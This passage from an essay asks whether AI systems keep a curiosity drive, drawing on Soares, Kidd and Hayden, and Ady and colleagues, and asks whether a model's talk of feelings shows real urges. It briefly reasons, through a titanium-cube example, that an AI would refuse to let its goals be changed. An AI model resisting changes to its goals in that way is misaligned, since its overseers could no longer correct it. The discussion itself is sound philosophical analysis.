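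A commenter on Soares's post asks how an agent would acquire that ability. The commenter argues that a superintelligent machine may be able to plan its investigations, but it has to become superintelligent first, and a reward for curiosity is an effective way to help it learn. Some researchers already add such rewards when they train language models to reason. The commenter seems right about training, at least where other rewards are rare, but the argument doesn't settle whether the machine would keep the drive once it could plan well.

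*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI which started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that an AI won't willingly give up its goals. Its example is an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to start seeking happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to value only useful discoveries, because it would then make fewer discoveries. A footnote in the supplement allows for this by excluding AIs that prefer to seek information in an emotional way. So an AI might replace its drive if the drive were only a habit that served other goals, but probably not if discovery had become one of its goals.

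### What behaviour can show

Behaviour can help distinguish an agent that values information for itself from one that values it only as a means. Suppose the learner has named the bias of coin A and can't change its answer. Another toss can't affect the prize, so a learner that wants only the money should refuse to pay a penny for it, while one that seeks information may accept. As with the monkeys that Kidd and Hayden discuss, the experimenter has to be sure the learner understands that the information is useless. A learner might also accept because it has a general policy of investigating whenever the price is low.

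An engineer can look up the reward used to train a machine, which is not possible with a monkey, but knowing the reward may not settle whether the machine is curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* points out that an AI rewarded for exploring early on might develop its own desires for information, which would probably differ from human curiosity.

Behaviour reveals much less about whether an agent feels an urge to know. Ady and colleagues tested a version of their agent in which curiosity was positive instead of aversive, with a reward at the target replacing the penalty for every step away from it. The two agents behaved almost identically, and when both used the same sequence of random numbers, their movements matched exactly for 1,071 steps. If one number represents discomfort and the other pleasant anticipation, an observer could not have told which agent was which, and neither number gives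 any reason to think that the agent felt something.

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they study whether human curiosity is unpleasant, but they can ask people how it feels. A machine's answer is harder to interpret. Soares warns that an AI may be good at predicting how people talk about emotions without having those emotions. A language model trained on human writing could therefore say that it is dying to know something whether or not it feels an urge to find out.
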